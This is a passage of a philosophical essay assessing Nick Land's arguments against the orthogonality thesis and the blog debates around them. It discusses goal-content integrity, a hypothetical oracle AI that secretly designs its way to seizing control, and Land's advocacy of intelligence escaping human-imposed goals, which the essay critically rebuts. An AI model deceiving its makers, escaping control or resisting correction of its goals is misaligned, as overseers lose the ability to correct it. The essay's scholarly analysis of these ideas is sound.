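Land calls this enlargement "hypertrophy", the medical term for the overgrowth of an organ. The taste for sweetness is an example. Liking sweet things helped our ancestors survive and breed, because sugar supplied energy, but people now want sweetness for its own sake. Pollack, who does not side with Land on this question, finds the second premise plausible even for justice, honour and love, if nature is all there is.

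But people also drink diet cola, which tastes sweet and has almost no calories. Their desire for sweetness came from a need for energy but no longer serves it. If final goals arise this way in nature, they can stop serving the needs they came from, and we should expect a great variety of them. We want paperclips only to hold paper together, so a machine that pursued them for their own sake would be an extreme case of an instrumental value turning into a final one.

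Land could not consistently dismiss such desires as malfunctions by arguing that a real purpose still does its original job. The original job of every human desire was to help spread genes, so by that test, spreading genes would be our only real purpose, which Land doesn't believe.

The drives themselves also raise a difficulty. *Anthropol*, a summary of lectures Land gave in 2015 for the New Centre, an online school, includes goal-content integrity among them and illustrates it with Yudkowsky's Gandhi. But a drive to protect one's goal requires having a goal. Land could say that the goal is simply to get more resources or more intelligence. That is coherent, but it describes one possible agent with one final goal and does not yet show that there couldn't be others.

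Even if every premise were true, the argument would apply only to purposes that have existed so far. To challenge Bostrom's claim about possible minds, Land would have to show that what has never occurred in nature could never occur at all, and the record of animals shaped by natural selection can't show that about machines that engineers design. The argument is more relevant to what we should expect. If final goals usually grow out of instrumental ones, people who train AI systems should worry about which of the systems' useful habits will turn into goals.

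Pollack objects to a different step, Land's claim that looking outside nature for "sovereign purposes" has no prospect of success. He calls this a statement of faith, since Land cannot know that there is no God to supply them. Pollack adds that if Land is right and nature contains no higher purpose, then Pollack is free to choose whatever goals he likes, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. This second reply is more damaging to Land's argument, and it doesn't depend on theology. Bostrom's thesis doesn't require purposes from outside nature, because a programmer who writes an objective into a machine is as much a part of nature as the machine.

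Some readers object to the claim that an AI would follow only Omohundro drives, because it would mean humanity is doomed. Land rightly answers that this would be a reason to be afraid, but not evidence that the claim is false.

### The stupid monster

"Stupid Monsters" is Land's reply to the paperclip maximiser, which he thinks combines enormous intelligence with an impossible stupidity. An advanced intelligence, he says, must be an entity "whose cognitive performance is (irreducibly) an action upon itself". Such a mind would examine its goals as well as the means to them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

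1. A mind becomes superintelligent by improving its own thinking.
2. In improving its thinking, it also acts on whatever moves it to think.
3. A mind that can act on its own motives will not go on serving an arbitrary goal that someone else gave it.
4. Therefore a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is not a coherent prospect.

This is the most ambitious of Land's arguments because it is the only one that would directly contradict Bostrom's claim about what is possible, though only for minds that improve themselves. Someone who denied the first premise could still imagine a superintelligence that its designers built in finished form, or Armstrong's combination of an oracle and a modest machine that acts on its answers.

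The third premise is the hardest to defend. The argument about Gandhi's first pill implies that a paperclip maximiser that examines its goal will nearly always keep it. Land needs to explain why self-examination would introduce a standard of judgement that the old goal didn't supply. He says that a self-improving mind acts on itself, but a mind could do that solely to make more paperclips.

Land cites two precedents. Humans invented contraception even though evolution shaped them to spread their genes, and the Israelites' descendants have not reliably kept the commandments Moses gave them. Both cases show how hard it is to make a goal last in something cleverer than the mechanism or rules meant to control it. That supports a claim about engineering that orthogonalists also make. Yudkowsky uses the same example of evolution to argue that a machine could easily end up with a goal its makers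 never intended.

Neither case shows an agent abandoning a final goal of its own because it has become more intelligent. People who use contraception never had the goal of spreading their genes, and they have not all turned to pursuing intelligence instead. They want careers, sleep, smaller families and many other things, which is roughly what an orthogonalist would predict.

"More Thought" makes the same point in ethical terms. Land borrows the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation, the lifelong work people do on their own character and judgement. He says that "Intelligence, to become anything, has to be a value for itself", and that a slave is not a full intelligence, so we have to choose which of the two we are trying to build. This is an attractive account of having a mind of one's own, but using it as a premise about paperclip maximisers risks settling the matter by definition, since a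 machine that Land would call a slave could be just as dangerous.

Land supported the argument further in the 2015 lectures. According to *Anthropol*, he thinks the paperclip story is a strange model of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. Making paperclips does nothing to make the machine more intelligent, so its supposed purpose plays no part in the loop that drives its growth. He also argues that natural selection kept animal intelligence in the service of reproduction over a very long period, whereas a machine would have no such constraint unless engineers supplied it, which might be harder than building the AI.

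The first point is correct, but orthogonalists already accept this one-way connection. The machine has reason enough to improve itself because more intelligence leads to more paperclips. The second point is stronger because it suggests that a goal with no part in the loop could wear away unless something actively preserves it. jessicata reaches a similar conclusion about "Stupid Monsters". She doesn't think Land has shown that a paperclip maximiser is impossible in theory, but thinks it would be very hard to build one that predictably kept its goal, partly because MIRI's researchers had so much trouble separating final goals from instrumental ones.

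### Growth against monkey business

In his third argument, Land accepts that minds with odd goals could exist but argues that they would lose. He wrote "Monkey Business" in 2013 against Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary who had worked at MIRI and wanted the economy to serve something beyond itself. Land answered with his old claim that means turn into ends. In modern history, he wrote, tools come to "dominate the social process", until the growth of resources becomes the goal that everything else serves.

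Land uses "monkey business" to mean what evolution taught primates to care about, such as status and mates, and he has little respect for it. "The Monkey Trap" argues that our ancestors' hands let them start a technological civilisation while they were still fairly stupid, whereas dolphins would have had to become much more intelligent first. He thinks people cooperate with capitalism because it looks like a better way of doing monkey business. He calls any attempt to hold capitalism to human purposes "advocacy for the perpetuation of stupidity", and in another post, "Romantic Delusion", he writes that "the organization of society to meet human needs is a degraded perversion".

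The argument, which he also states in "Against Orthogonality", has these steps:

1. Intelligent systems compete, and nobody is able to stop the competition.
2. A system that uses all its intelligence to become more intelligent grows faster than one that spends some of it on another goal.
3. Over time, the faster-growing system displaces the slower one.
4. Therefore the intelligences that last will be the ones that serve their own growth.

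In a long enough race, a goal that slows a system's growth even slightly becomes a serious handicap. Suppose two systems start at the same size. One reinvests everything and doubles its capacity each year, so after t years it has grown by a factor of 2ᵗ. The other gives up one per cent of that growth rate to make paperclips, and grows by a factor of 2^(0.99t). The first system is then 2^(0.01t) times as large as the second, which is only twice as large after a century but 1,024 times as large after a thousand years.

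The calculation assumes that a goal puts a system at a disadvantage throughout the race. But a patient paperclip maximiser could reinvest everything until it had no rivals left and only then start making paperclips, because that would give it more paperclips in the end. Land would have to add that having such a plan slows a system down even while it waits, or that the waiting never ends. He would also have to rule out a singleton. He argued earlier that rival states cannot risk holding back, and in the lectures he applies this argument to AI safety rules. That makes the first premise plausible for the present world, but it doesn't establish what would happen after one competitor had won.

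This argument is against the belief that a strange goal, once installed in a superintelligence, could shape the distant future. It doesn't count against Bostrom's thesis itself, since a paperclip maximiser has to be possible before anything can outcompete it. Land's second and third arguments therefore work better as alternatives than together, because if "Stupid Monsters" is right, there will be no superintelligent paperclip maximisers for selection to remove.

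"Pythia Unbound" illustrates the same idea, starting from a story that orthogonalists told about an oracle AI. The AI's goal is to have people press its reward button as often as possible. When someone asks it for a cure for a disease, it supplies a design that secretly gives it control of the physical world, then converts much of the Earth into machinery for protecting and pressing the button. Orthogonalists tell the story as a warning, but Land sides with the machine. He uses "Pythia", after the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi, as his name for any intelligence that escapes the goals people impose on it and goes on to improve itself.

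Land finds it absurd that a mind capable of what the machine does in the story would still be devoted to its button. But the machine escapes its makers because they stand between it and more reward from the button, and it keeps that goal throughout. Land treats escape from human control as escape from any fixed purpose, but the story shows only escape from human control. To argue that the machine would also lose its fixed purpose, he has to rely on competition, and by the end of the story the machine has no competitors.

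### The diagonal

In "Will-to-Think", Land opposes orthogonality with what he calls a diagonal. If intelligence and goals are two axes at right angles, they increase together along a diagonal line. He explained the method more fully in the 2015 lectures, with Georg Cantor and Immanuel Kant as his models.

Cantor, a nineteenth-century mathematician, used a diagonal to prove that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list of these sequences, we can build a new one from the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal, swapping each 0 for a 1 and each 1 for a 0. The new sequence differs from the nth sequence on the list at its nth digit, so it isn't on the list.

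Kant distinguished analytic statements, which merely spell out the meaning of their terms, from synthetic ones, which add something. He also distinguished statements we can know a priori, without relying on experience, from those we can know only a posteriori, through experience. He crossed the two distinctions to make a grid and argued that some statements are both synthetic and a priori, though it is natural to assume that everything a priori is analytic. He thought arithmetic was an example.

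Land hopes to do the same with beliefs and desires, or means and ends. He argues that orthogonalists overlook the will-to-think, a desire to think better even when this may change what one values, which belongs to both intelligence and motivation. He thinks Hume's famous claim that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" is open to challenge, because Hume distrusted the step from "is" to "ought" but states an "ought" about reason.

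The diagonal method is good for finding possibilities that a neat pair of categories hides. Cantor's use of it was decisive because his opponent claimed to have listed everything, so a single omission refuted him. Bostrom makes no such claim, and his scheme already includes a mind whose final goal is to think better, as a combination of high intelligence and that goal. To refute Bostrom, Land has to show that superintelligent minds can have no other final goal.

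### The altered pill

Land's best-known argument begins with Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. Land objects that this example makes the problem too easy, because the pill changes Gandhi's values without improving his understanding. He proposes instead a pill that would vastly improve Gandhi's ability to think but might also lead him to revise his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi could follow the reasoning behind any revision only after taking the pill.

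Land says that the choice turns on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. The pill would make Gandhi think much better, and might change his values in ways he can't foresee.
2. If he refuses it to protect his present values, he is trusting those values above better thinking.
3. He can defend the refusal only by thinking about it, so he relies on what he has declined to trust.
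4. The refusal therefore undermines itself, and those who refuse will in the long run lose to those who accept.
5. So anyone who wants something consistently should want intelligence to grow, wherever it leads.

Land says that agreeing to think about the question already decides it. He writes that "only one side is able to think the problem through without subverting itself", and concludes that "what we really want, is Pythia".

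This is a much better argument about human beings than the other three. Most of us have changed our minds about something important after learning more. Parents send their children to university knowing the children may come home with a different religion, or none. Someone who refused to think about his values in case he changed them would seem to be giving up the only way to find out whether they were any good. Land also has a point that thinking can change our values even without a pill.

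The fourth step combines the claim that refusal is inconsistent with the claim that it is a losing strategy. The second claim repeats the selection argument and, like it, requires a competition that never ends. Losing also wouldn't make Gandhi's refusal wrong, unless whatever wins is right. Critics have questioned whether Gandhi has only two options, since he might look for a safer way of becoming more intelligent.

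Land's claim of inconsistency assumes that when better thinking changes our values, it tends to improve them. Many people believe this, and it makes sense if we can be mistaken about what is valuable, as we can about the distance to the sun. But if values can't be right or wrong, Gandhi's new values would merely be different from his old ones, and he could refuse this pill for the same reason he refused the first. He could trust intelligence completely on questions of fact without trusting it on what to want. Land does offer a standard for values in another post, "Intelligence and the Good", where he says that even a confused struggle towards greater intelligence is good in itself. But only readers who don't already accept that standard need the pill argument, and they don't yet have a reason to accept its last step.

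Land wrote "Will-to-Think" partly in answer to the blogger Nyan Sandwich, who had asked him to separate three questions: whether an unconstrained intelligence explosion is possible, whether anyone could bring it about, and whether it would be desirable. The pill thought experiment mostly concerns the third. Land thinks the questions belong together, because an intelligence that nobody wanted, including itself, would never get started. "If it cannot make itself wanted", he says of the will-to-think, "it cannot make itself at all."

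That may well be true of the process as a whole, but an agent can desire intelligence without having it as a final goal. A paperclip maximiser offered Land's pill would want the extra intelligence in order to make paperclips, and would prefer any upgrade that left its goal unchanged. It would not face the question of what to trust as a guide to the right thing. jessicata says she is inclined to take the pill herself, and that values we have thought about are better than values we haven't. She applies this to people, and doesn't think it settles what an idealised machine with a fixed goal would do.

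## Land's exchanges with rationalist bloggers

Land wrote most of his posts on orthogonality during arguments with other bloggers. Several had learned about AI on LessWrong and then moved towards neoreaction, so they shared some of his politics but rejected his view of intelligence. Scott Alexander, his best-known critic, rejected both his politics and his view of intelligence.

### Anissimov and the purpose of the economy

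Michael Anissimov, a former media director of MIRI, was by 2013 writing for More Right, a neoreactionary group blog whose name plays on LessWrong. That autumn he and Land argued on Twitter about what an advanced AI would value, in a discussion Land called long and mutually frustrating. Anissimov referred Land to recent papers defending orthogonality, and Land responded with "Against Orthogonality".

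They also argued about capitalism, which led to "Monkey Business". Both men had started from Yarvin's proposal to run the state like a company. Anissimov saw it as a return to something like monarchy, while Land saw it as making government one more business. According to Land, Anissimov held that the economy "should (and must be) subordinated to something beyond itself".

Pollack later defended the same position at more length. He says that we eat to stay alive, not for the sake of eating. Similarly, capitalism provides resources that people need before they can pursue other aims, such as relieving poverty or having time for something besides work. If accumulating resources becomes the aim, the means has become the end. Pollack also saw that anyone who takes this position has to say what belongs at the top of the hierarchy of purposes. Anissimov's principle, as Land reports it, doesn't specify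 this.

Land conceded that modernity had turned means into ends, and he called the traditionalist complaint about this coherent. He added that economists also take the traditional side when they treat human consumption as the purpose of production. But he thought the reversal was what happens when intelligence grows. He believed that intelligence began as a tool for survival and then developed aims of its own, and that capitalism was doing the same. He dismissed the human purposes that Anissimov wanted to restore as monkey business, with the emperor's harem as the typical result.

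The point about intelligence is a good argument against a traditionalist. If human thought has outgrown the function for which it evolved, anyone who values philosophy or music has already benefited from one reversal of means and ends, and can't object to all of them. He can still object to the next one, because it might destroy the things he values that the first produced. The harem example is also selective, since people have spent their surpluses on hospitals and observatories too.

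Land's summary combines a value judgement, that the economy should serve something else, with a claim suggested by the word "must", that a society won't last otherwise. His history of tools escaping their users is relevant to whether anyone can keep the economy subordinate, but not to whether they should try.

### Roko's basilisk

Land was more amused by a scandal on LessWrong itself. In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible. The sooner such a machine exists, the more good it can do, so it would want people in its past to have built it quickly. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish those who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because only people who had heard the argument would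 be at risk.

The argument has an obvious gap, because once the machine exists, punishing people can't make it exist any earlier. A machine that considered only the consequences of each act would therefore have no reason to punish anyone. Roko needed a machine that follows a policy of punishing because people in the past could have predicted the policy and responded to it. Yudkowsky had been working on decision theories in which an agent can reason somewhat like this, which is partly why the argument worried some readers. He deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later said that he had not believed the argument but thought it irresponsible to publish such ideas.

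The ban made the basilisk famous. In a post called "In the Mouth of Madness", Land treated the affair as a spectacular failure to contain a supposedly dangerous idea, one that delighted him. He wrote that "retrochronic AI infiltration is already driving people out of their minds, right now" ("retrochronic" means working backwards in time). The affair seemed a perfect example of what he called an invasion from the future, since a machine that didn't exist was already changing how people behaved.

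Roko's readers were reacting to beliefs about a future machine that they already held in 2010, so, as with cyberspace, the future did not have to influence the past. The basilisk also fits poorly with Land's own position. It punishes people because it is devoted to a goal its makers gave it, and he says a superintelligence would not be devoted to such a goal.

### Capturing Gnon

By 2014 the argument had turned to selection, including selection through markets and wars as well as genes. Land used the name Gnon, a reversed acronym of "Nature or Nature's God", for whatever determines which things survive. Using this name, religious and atheist neoreactionaries could agree that reality has rules, and that people suffer for ignoring them, without agreeing on who made the rules.

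A commenter on Pollack's blog wondered whether Gnon gave Land the external purpose he claimed to do without, in the form of God's will. Pollack replied that evolution and God are both external to us, but evolution is mindless and purposeless, whereas a true higher purpose would stand above nature. His distinction fits Land's use of "Gnon", which removes whatever fails but has no plan for what remains.

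Nyan Sandwich, a pseudonymous blogger who had come from LessWrong, took up the idea in "Capturing Gnon". He divided Gnon into four processes: capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas. He argued that these had made us what we are, but would harm us when circumstances changed. Evolution can favour worse traits, and people who no longer earn enough to live can starve even in a productive economy. Nyan concluded that humans should bring all four under control.

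His grim programme would replace free choice of partners with patriarchy and eugenics, open debate with a "rational theocracy", and ordinary politics with a strong military hierarchy. He wanted to contain the market while keeping its productive power, and to plan for a controlled singularity, the point at which machine intelligence takes off. He admitted that he didn't know how to achieve any of this. He also didn't explain why the people in charge would use such powers well, which is a serious gap in a plan for rescuing human values from blind forces.

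Another neoreactionary blogger, Hurlock, attacked the essay for its faith in planning. He drew on the tradition of spontaneous order, which goes back to Adam Ferguson and the Scottish Enlightenment. In that tradition, institutions such as language, money and common law arise from people's actions without anyone designing them. Hurlock thought that nobody could control Gnon and that people gain whatever freedom they can have by submitting to it.

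### Moloch

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had written for LessWrong before starting the blog Slate Star Codex, answered all three men in "Meditations on Moloch" in July 2014. He had published a long rebuttal of neoreaction the year before, aimed mostly at its claims about history, but the new essay was about competition. Its title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, a god to whom the ancients supposedly sacrificed children, stands for the cruelty of industrial society. Alexander uses the name for competition that forces people to sacrifice what they care about.

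One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If k farms have no filter, then:

- a farm with a filter earns 700 − k dollars
- a farm without one earns 1,000 − k dollars

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he is $299 better off whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, k reaches 1,000 and nobody earns anything, whereas each would have earned $700 if they had all kept their filters on.

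Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, overpopulation and the growth of cancer cells. Competitors want more of something, and one of them discovers that he can get it by giving up something else he values. The others have to copy him or lose. They end up level again, but without what they gave up, and then someone finds the next thing to sacrifice.

Alexander gives four reasons why competition hasn't already destroyed everything people value. Sometimes resources are so plentiful that competitors can afford to be wasteful. Physical limits prevent some sacrifices, since even a slave owner has to let his slaves sleep. Some competitions reward pleasing people, as when a firm has to satisfy its customers. And people can coordinate, usually through governments. He thinks technology threatens the first three. A population can eventually grow to use up any surplus, and machines don't need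 sleep. If machines replace workers and customers, firms will no longer have to please anyone. Better technology might help coordination, but it might also help whoever wants to escape it.

Alexander illustrates where this process ends with a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had just come out. Bostrom describes an economy with extraordinarily advanced technology in which competition has eliminated every being that could enjoy it. He calls this a "Disneyland without children".

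Alexander thought "Capturing Gnon" described the problem correctly but proposed a solution that could not work. He argued that if one country builds Nyan's protected society, its neighbours will go on competing and will send it their armies, their cheap goods and their ideas. The country must then compete too, lose, or spend more and more on its defences. Its rulers will have to choose whichever version of their society can survive, even if it is not humane.

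As Alexander understood him, Land thinks civilisations decline when they deny natural law, for example by supporting people who couldn't survive alone, and that they would do better to conform to Gnon. Alexander replied that obedience brings no reward, because Gnon is indifferent to people. Those who work hard and follow every traditional maxim die too, and the process that favoured a virtuous society in one century may wipe it out in the next.

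This is a strong answer to Hurlock, who recommended submission partly as a way to survive, but it is weaker against what Land wrote about machines. Land never promised that people who served the process would survive it, and in "Meltdown" he predicted that nothing human would. Land and Alexander made almost the same forecast about what unrestrained competition does to human values.

### The gardener

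Alexander's solution was a benevolent superintelligence. He accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible. If several AIs went through one at once, competition between them would be fatal. But the process might be so fast that one machine got far ahead of everything else and could prevent all future competition. Such a machine would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. If it shared human values, it could act as a gardener and let them flourish. Hurlock had called such ambitions hubris, but Alexander thought it was greater hubris to expect blind forces to spare humanity.

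Alexander's hope for a gardener depends on the orthogonality thesis as much as the fear of a paperclip maximiser does, because the gardener has to become vastly more intelligent than its makers and still want what they wanted. If Land is right that a superintelligence would reject any goal its makers gave it, it would reject kindness to humans as well as making paperclips. So if Alexander had agreed with Land to escape the paperclip maximiser, he would also have lost the only rescue he believed in.

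Land's clearest case against a gardener, a machine that would end competition for ever, is in "Hell-Baked", which doesn't mention Alexander. "Hell-Baked" claims that whatever escapes selection degenerates. On that view, a gardener would ruin whatever it was protecting. Alexander can agree that selection produced our values but deny that they need continued selection to survive. A gardener could also keep testing things. Scientists discard failed theories without killing the people who believed them, and Land admired experiments as a substitute for the battlefield. If experiments can partly replace selection, a world without deadly competition need not stagnate.

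The fish farms raise a difficulty that Land can't dismiss by calling human values monkey business. With filters, the thousand farms together earn $700,000 a month, and without them they earn nothing. Competition there destroys the resources that growth depends on. Land could answer that a lake whose farmers enforce the filters will eventually outcompete a lake whose farmers don't. That may be true, but the winning lake would succeed by restraining competition among its own farmers. Land then has to explain why this kind of restraint could work for a lake, a firm or a state but never for the whole world. His explanation is that states have rivals and so can't hold back, but a single machine with an overwhelming lead would not be in that position.

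Alexander's plan requires the leading machine to have a large lead and the right goals on the first attempt. He gave reasons to think a large lead was possible, but his essay contains no method for choosing the machine's goals. A gardener with slightly wrong values would be as hard to remove as a good one, and the absence of competitors would then be a disaster.

### Bostrom's book and Nyan's questions

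Both sides could draw on *Superintelligence*. It contains the orthogonality thesis, but it also contains the image of a Disneyland without children, which Alexander borrowed. That scenario is close to Land's argument from competition, except that the book presents it as a danger to avoid.

Land mostly responded to the orthogonality half. "Stupid Monsters" was a reply to an interview Bostrom gave when the book appeared, in which Bostrom introduced the danger by asking people to suppose an AI that only wanted paperclips. Land complained that the discussion always started with this monster, which he thought too stupid to exist. The complaint about emphasis has some merit, because a reader who knows only the paperclip story could miss how much attention Bostrom gives to competition. But Bostrom chose a silly goal to make a logical point that doesn't depend on anyone expecting paperclips in particular.

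Nyan had asked Land his three questions about an unconstrained intelligence explosion. He wanted to know why, if it was possible and feasible, people should not steer it towards a future in which humans and their descendants flourish. He called himself a "human-supremacist" rather than a cosmist, someone who puts the growth of intelligence in the universe ahead of humanity. He suspected that Land regarded steering as a kind of blasphemy.

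Land welcomed the questions because he thought they faithfully expressed what people around LessWrong assumed, but he insisted on answering them together. At the end of "Will-to-Think", after the argument about Gandhi's second pill, he restated his case in its simplest form, arguing that a superior mind would solve any problem we have better than we would, so our first priority should be to create superior minds.

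Leaving a problem to a superior mind works when everyone agrees on what would count as a solution, as with curing malaria. But Nyan was asking what that mind should be for. A mind that is better at answering questions would help him only if it tried to answer his, and he and Land disagreed about whether it would. Nyan could accept Land's priority and still insist on settling the machine's goals first, as the rationalists had been proposing all along.

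Nyan's three questions also show where Land and Alexander disagreed. Both thought a runaway intelligence was possible and likely to be bad for human beings if nobody intervened. Alexander saw one narrow chance of steering it, while Land thought the attempt would fail. They disagreed more deeply about whether the loss of human values would be regrettable. Alexander could have been wrong about the chance of steering and still been right to regret the outcome. Land obscures this by insisting on answering the questions together, because he can then treat a prediction about who will win as a reason to want them to win.

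### Yudkowsky's silence

Land used Yudkowsky's examples more than any other orthogonalist's, but there is no known record of Yudkowsky answering Land's arguments directly. He may have mentioned Land in passing on social media. In November 2013, after a journalist connected LessWrong with neoreaction, Yudkowsky publicly denied that More Right was an offshoot of his site and said that LessWrong was explicitly on the side of the Enlightenment. His statement was about politics and didn't address orthogonality.

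However, he had once held a view much like the one in "Will-to-Think". In "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he declared that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are", and that any further problems were not ours to solve. He reasoned at the time that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it, and that if life has none, building the machine would do no harm.

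In a series of posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described how he had given this up. He had come to think that even if there were a fact about what is right, a machine would act on it only if something in its design made it do so, and he had been planning to build one without knowing what that something was. Critics find the same gap in Land's argument, and Yudkowsky had described it five years before Land started his blog.

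## Ray Brassier's break with Land and his use of Sellars

Ray Brassier also moved away from a position close to Land's, though he came from Land's circle at Warwick rather than the rationalist blogs. In September 2010, while he and Robin Mackay were preparing Land's collected writings for publication, he gave a talk at Goldsmiths in London arguing that Land's programme defeats itself. He still admired Land, and in their introduction to the collection he and Mackay defend republishing the essays mainly for their "unalloyed brilliance". But Brassier had come to think that Land could not account for thinking, including Land's own, and he built his alternative on the work of Wilfrid Sellars.

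### From extinction to reasons

Brassier came closest to Land in his first book, *Nihil Unbound* (2007). He argued that because the sun will burn out and all thought on earth will end before the universe does, philosophers should stop treating reality as if it depended on how it appears to us. Le (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?*, points out that Land had used death in much the same way. Le thinks both look for something that escapes the human point of view, but Land looks to capitalism and the AI he expects it to produce, while Brassier looks to the natural sciences, which keep replacing their own best theories.

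By 2011 Brassier was unhappy with the book. In an email that appears in Anarchai's *brassiers nihilism concepts and objects* (2011), he wrote that it "equivocates in a dangerous and misleading fashion between the logical and the ontological". For example, the sun's burning out is an event, but our justification for expecting it is a relation between claims, which an astronomer can't find by looking at the sun. Sellars offered a way to distinguish the two without treating reasons as supernatural.

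### The thermometer and the person

Suppose a thermometer in a room reads 20 degrees, and a woman there says "It's 20 degrees." Both respond reliably to the temperature. Someone could also train a parrot to say the same sentence whenever the room reached 20 degrees.

Only the woman makes a claim. When she says that it is 20 degrees, she commits herself to other claims, such as that it is warmer than 15 degrees. If someone asks how she knows, she can give a reason, and if she learns that she misread the dial, she ought to take the claim back. When the thermometer sticks, we mend it or throw it away, but we don't expect it to take anything back. Sellars held that when we say someone knows something, we describe her state and also place her in the space of reasons, where people justify what they say.

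In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), he used this idea to attack what he called the myth of the given. Many philosophers had thought that knowledge rests on experiences that justify our beliefs without depending on anything we have learned. Sellars replied that they were trying to hold three views that cannot all be true:

1. To have a sensation of red is already to know that something is red.
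2. We can have sensations without having learned anything.
3. We have to learn before we can know that something is red.

Sellars gave up the first. A sensation can cause a belief, but it can't justify the belief for someone who has no concepts.

Sellars illustrated this with a story about John, who works in a tie shop. When the shop installs electric lighting, John tells a customer that a blue tie is green. The customer takes him outside to see it in daylight, and after this happens a few times, John learns to say that the tie only looks green. He learns to say "it looks green" after "it is green", even though "it looks green" seems safer and more basic. He has to know how lighting affects colours before he can report how the tie looks without claiming that it is that colour.

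Sellars also required anyone making a report to know that such reports are reliable, which makes it hard to see how a child could begin. His answer was that adults first train the child to respond correctly, and the child can later look back on those responses as evidence of reliability. Many critics still find his standard too demanding, because babies and animals seem to know things. Even if they are right, reacting to the temperature still differs from being able to defend a claim about it.

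A follower of Sellars can use the argument against Land, who distrusted concepts and hoped to make contact with something outside them through intense experience. Having an experience, however overwhelming, is not enough for a person to know what he is in contact with.

### How a norm can exist in a physical world

Chess shows how norms can exist among physical things. A bishop can be wood, ivory or a shape on a screen, because what makes it a bishop is its role in the game. Nothing in physics stops a player from sliding it straight up the board, but the move is illegal. A physicist could in principle explain every movement of the pieces, but she could not tell from the physics alone which moves were illegal, because she would explain legal and illegal moves in the same way.

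We also can't define the rules of chess as whatever players usually do, because if most members of a club castled while in check, they would still be making a mistake. Sellars therefore held that norms are causally reducible but logically irreducible. We can explain why people follow and enforce rules without mentioning anything beyond the natural world, but "you ought to" doesn't mean the same as any description of what people do.

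In a 1969 essay on language, Sellars observed that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. The clock can't follow this rule, so someone has to repair it when it goes wrong. Children learning to talk begin in a similar position. Their parents correct them until they respond as they should, and they become full speakers only when they grasp the rules and can correct others.

Sellars placed this in a larger account of two images of the human being. In the manifest image, people have thoughts and intentions and are responsible for what they do. The scientific image describes them in terms of things we can't ordinarily see, such as particles and brain processes. Sellars treated science as the final authority on what the world contains, but he thought we would still need the language of persons to say what anyone ought to do. Even so, he wrote in a passage that Le quotes, there is "no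 barrier in principle to the identification of conceptual thinking with neurophysiological process" if we define thoughts by the roles they play.

In "Concepts and Objects" (2011), Brassier likewise says that "meaningless yet tractable mechanisms" in brains and societies generate meaning. He can therefore accept much of Land's picture of impersonal processes working through people, but he denies that thought is just another such process. In *Escape Velocities*, Williams (2013) reports Brassier's argument that if thinking were only a difference within being, everything would think to some extent. The thermometer would then think a little, and we could no longer explain what the woman does that it doesn't.

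### The talk at Goldsmiths

According to Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021), the Goldsmiths symposium was the first public event on accelerationism. Brassier told the audience that, before asking whether a politics of accelerationism was feasible, they had to ask whether the idea made sense. He had several reasons to think it didn't.

Land regards our concepts as by-products of deeper material processes, which they misrepresent. Brassier first asked how Land could then know anything about those processes. Le adds that Deleuze could at least appeal to intuition, whereas Land had ruled this out. According to Brassier, Land responded by asking whether his practice intensified the process instead of whether his account was true.

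Brassier then raised a problem about action. If a person has to keep intensifying the process, and the process dissolves persons, eventually no one is left to intensify it. Brassier asked, "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" Xenogothic compares the accelerationist to a car that something else is driving, and it is hard to see what it would mean to tell that car to go faster.

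The paradox is weaker than it first appears. Someone who takes a sleeping pill can, without contradiction, will a state in which he will not be willing anything. Land could similarly want to start a process that will later continue without him. But accelerationists have to do more than start the process. They have to tell acceleration apart from mere collapse and adjust what they do, which requires judgement, the capacity Land wants to dissolve. Land could reply that the process needs no help, but then he would have no reason to recommend it.

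Brassier's last objection was political. An accelerationist might support capitalism only as a means, believing that it will eventually destroy itself or produce something beyond human beings. Brassier called this a "pretense of instrumental distance", which collapses because such a person can no longer separate what he does from the ends it serves. He warned that people with tactics but no strategy will end up working for those who have one, so someone who set out to serve an inhuman future would instead serve ordinary businessmen and politicians.

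This objection builds on a 2009 interview in which he said that global capitalism still depends on the "banal personal and psychological traits" of its traders, managers and shoppers. This counts against Land's picture of capital as purely inhuman, but it doesn't show that capital does what those people want. The fish farmers in Alexander's example made every decision themselves and still produced a result none of them wanted.

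Brassier wanted to preserve what he called "a locus of rational agency". In a passage that appears in After Nature's *Brassier and speculative idealism* (2012), he says that anyone who simply fuses thought with material reality ends in "an impotent short-circuit". People can change the course of events only if they can compare how things are with how they could be. In a later essay, "That Which Is Not", he connects this idea with Plato's discovery of non-being, which he defends against philosophers who treat thinking as one more part of material reality. We can think what is not so, for example that a 15-degree room is at 20 degrees, but a physical process can't be mistaken in this way unless someone gives it a standard to meet.

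### Thinking without a self

Land had given up the individual self and, with it, human agency. In "The View from Nowhere" (2011), Brassier also gives up the self but keeps rational agency.

Brassier draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that no one has ever had a self. In Metzinger's account, the brain builds a model of the organism it belongs to but cannot recognise the model as a model, much as we look through a clean window without noticing the glass. We therefore seem to have an inner self that owns our experiences, but only the model exists. Brassier and Metzinger also gave a joint public talk under the essay's title. Arika's *The View From Nowhere Part 1* describes the talk as being about how neuroscience is revealing the physical basis of personal experience.

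The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had objected to such claims on the grounds that scientists have to justify their theories to one another, so a theory that did away with persons would leave no one to judge it. Brassier accepts that science needs justification but denies that justification needs an inner self. In Sellars's account, the ability to follow and revise rules makes someone a thinker, and a being could have that ability while understanding that it is no one in particular.

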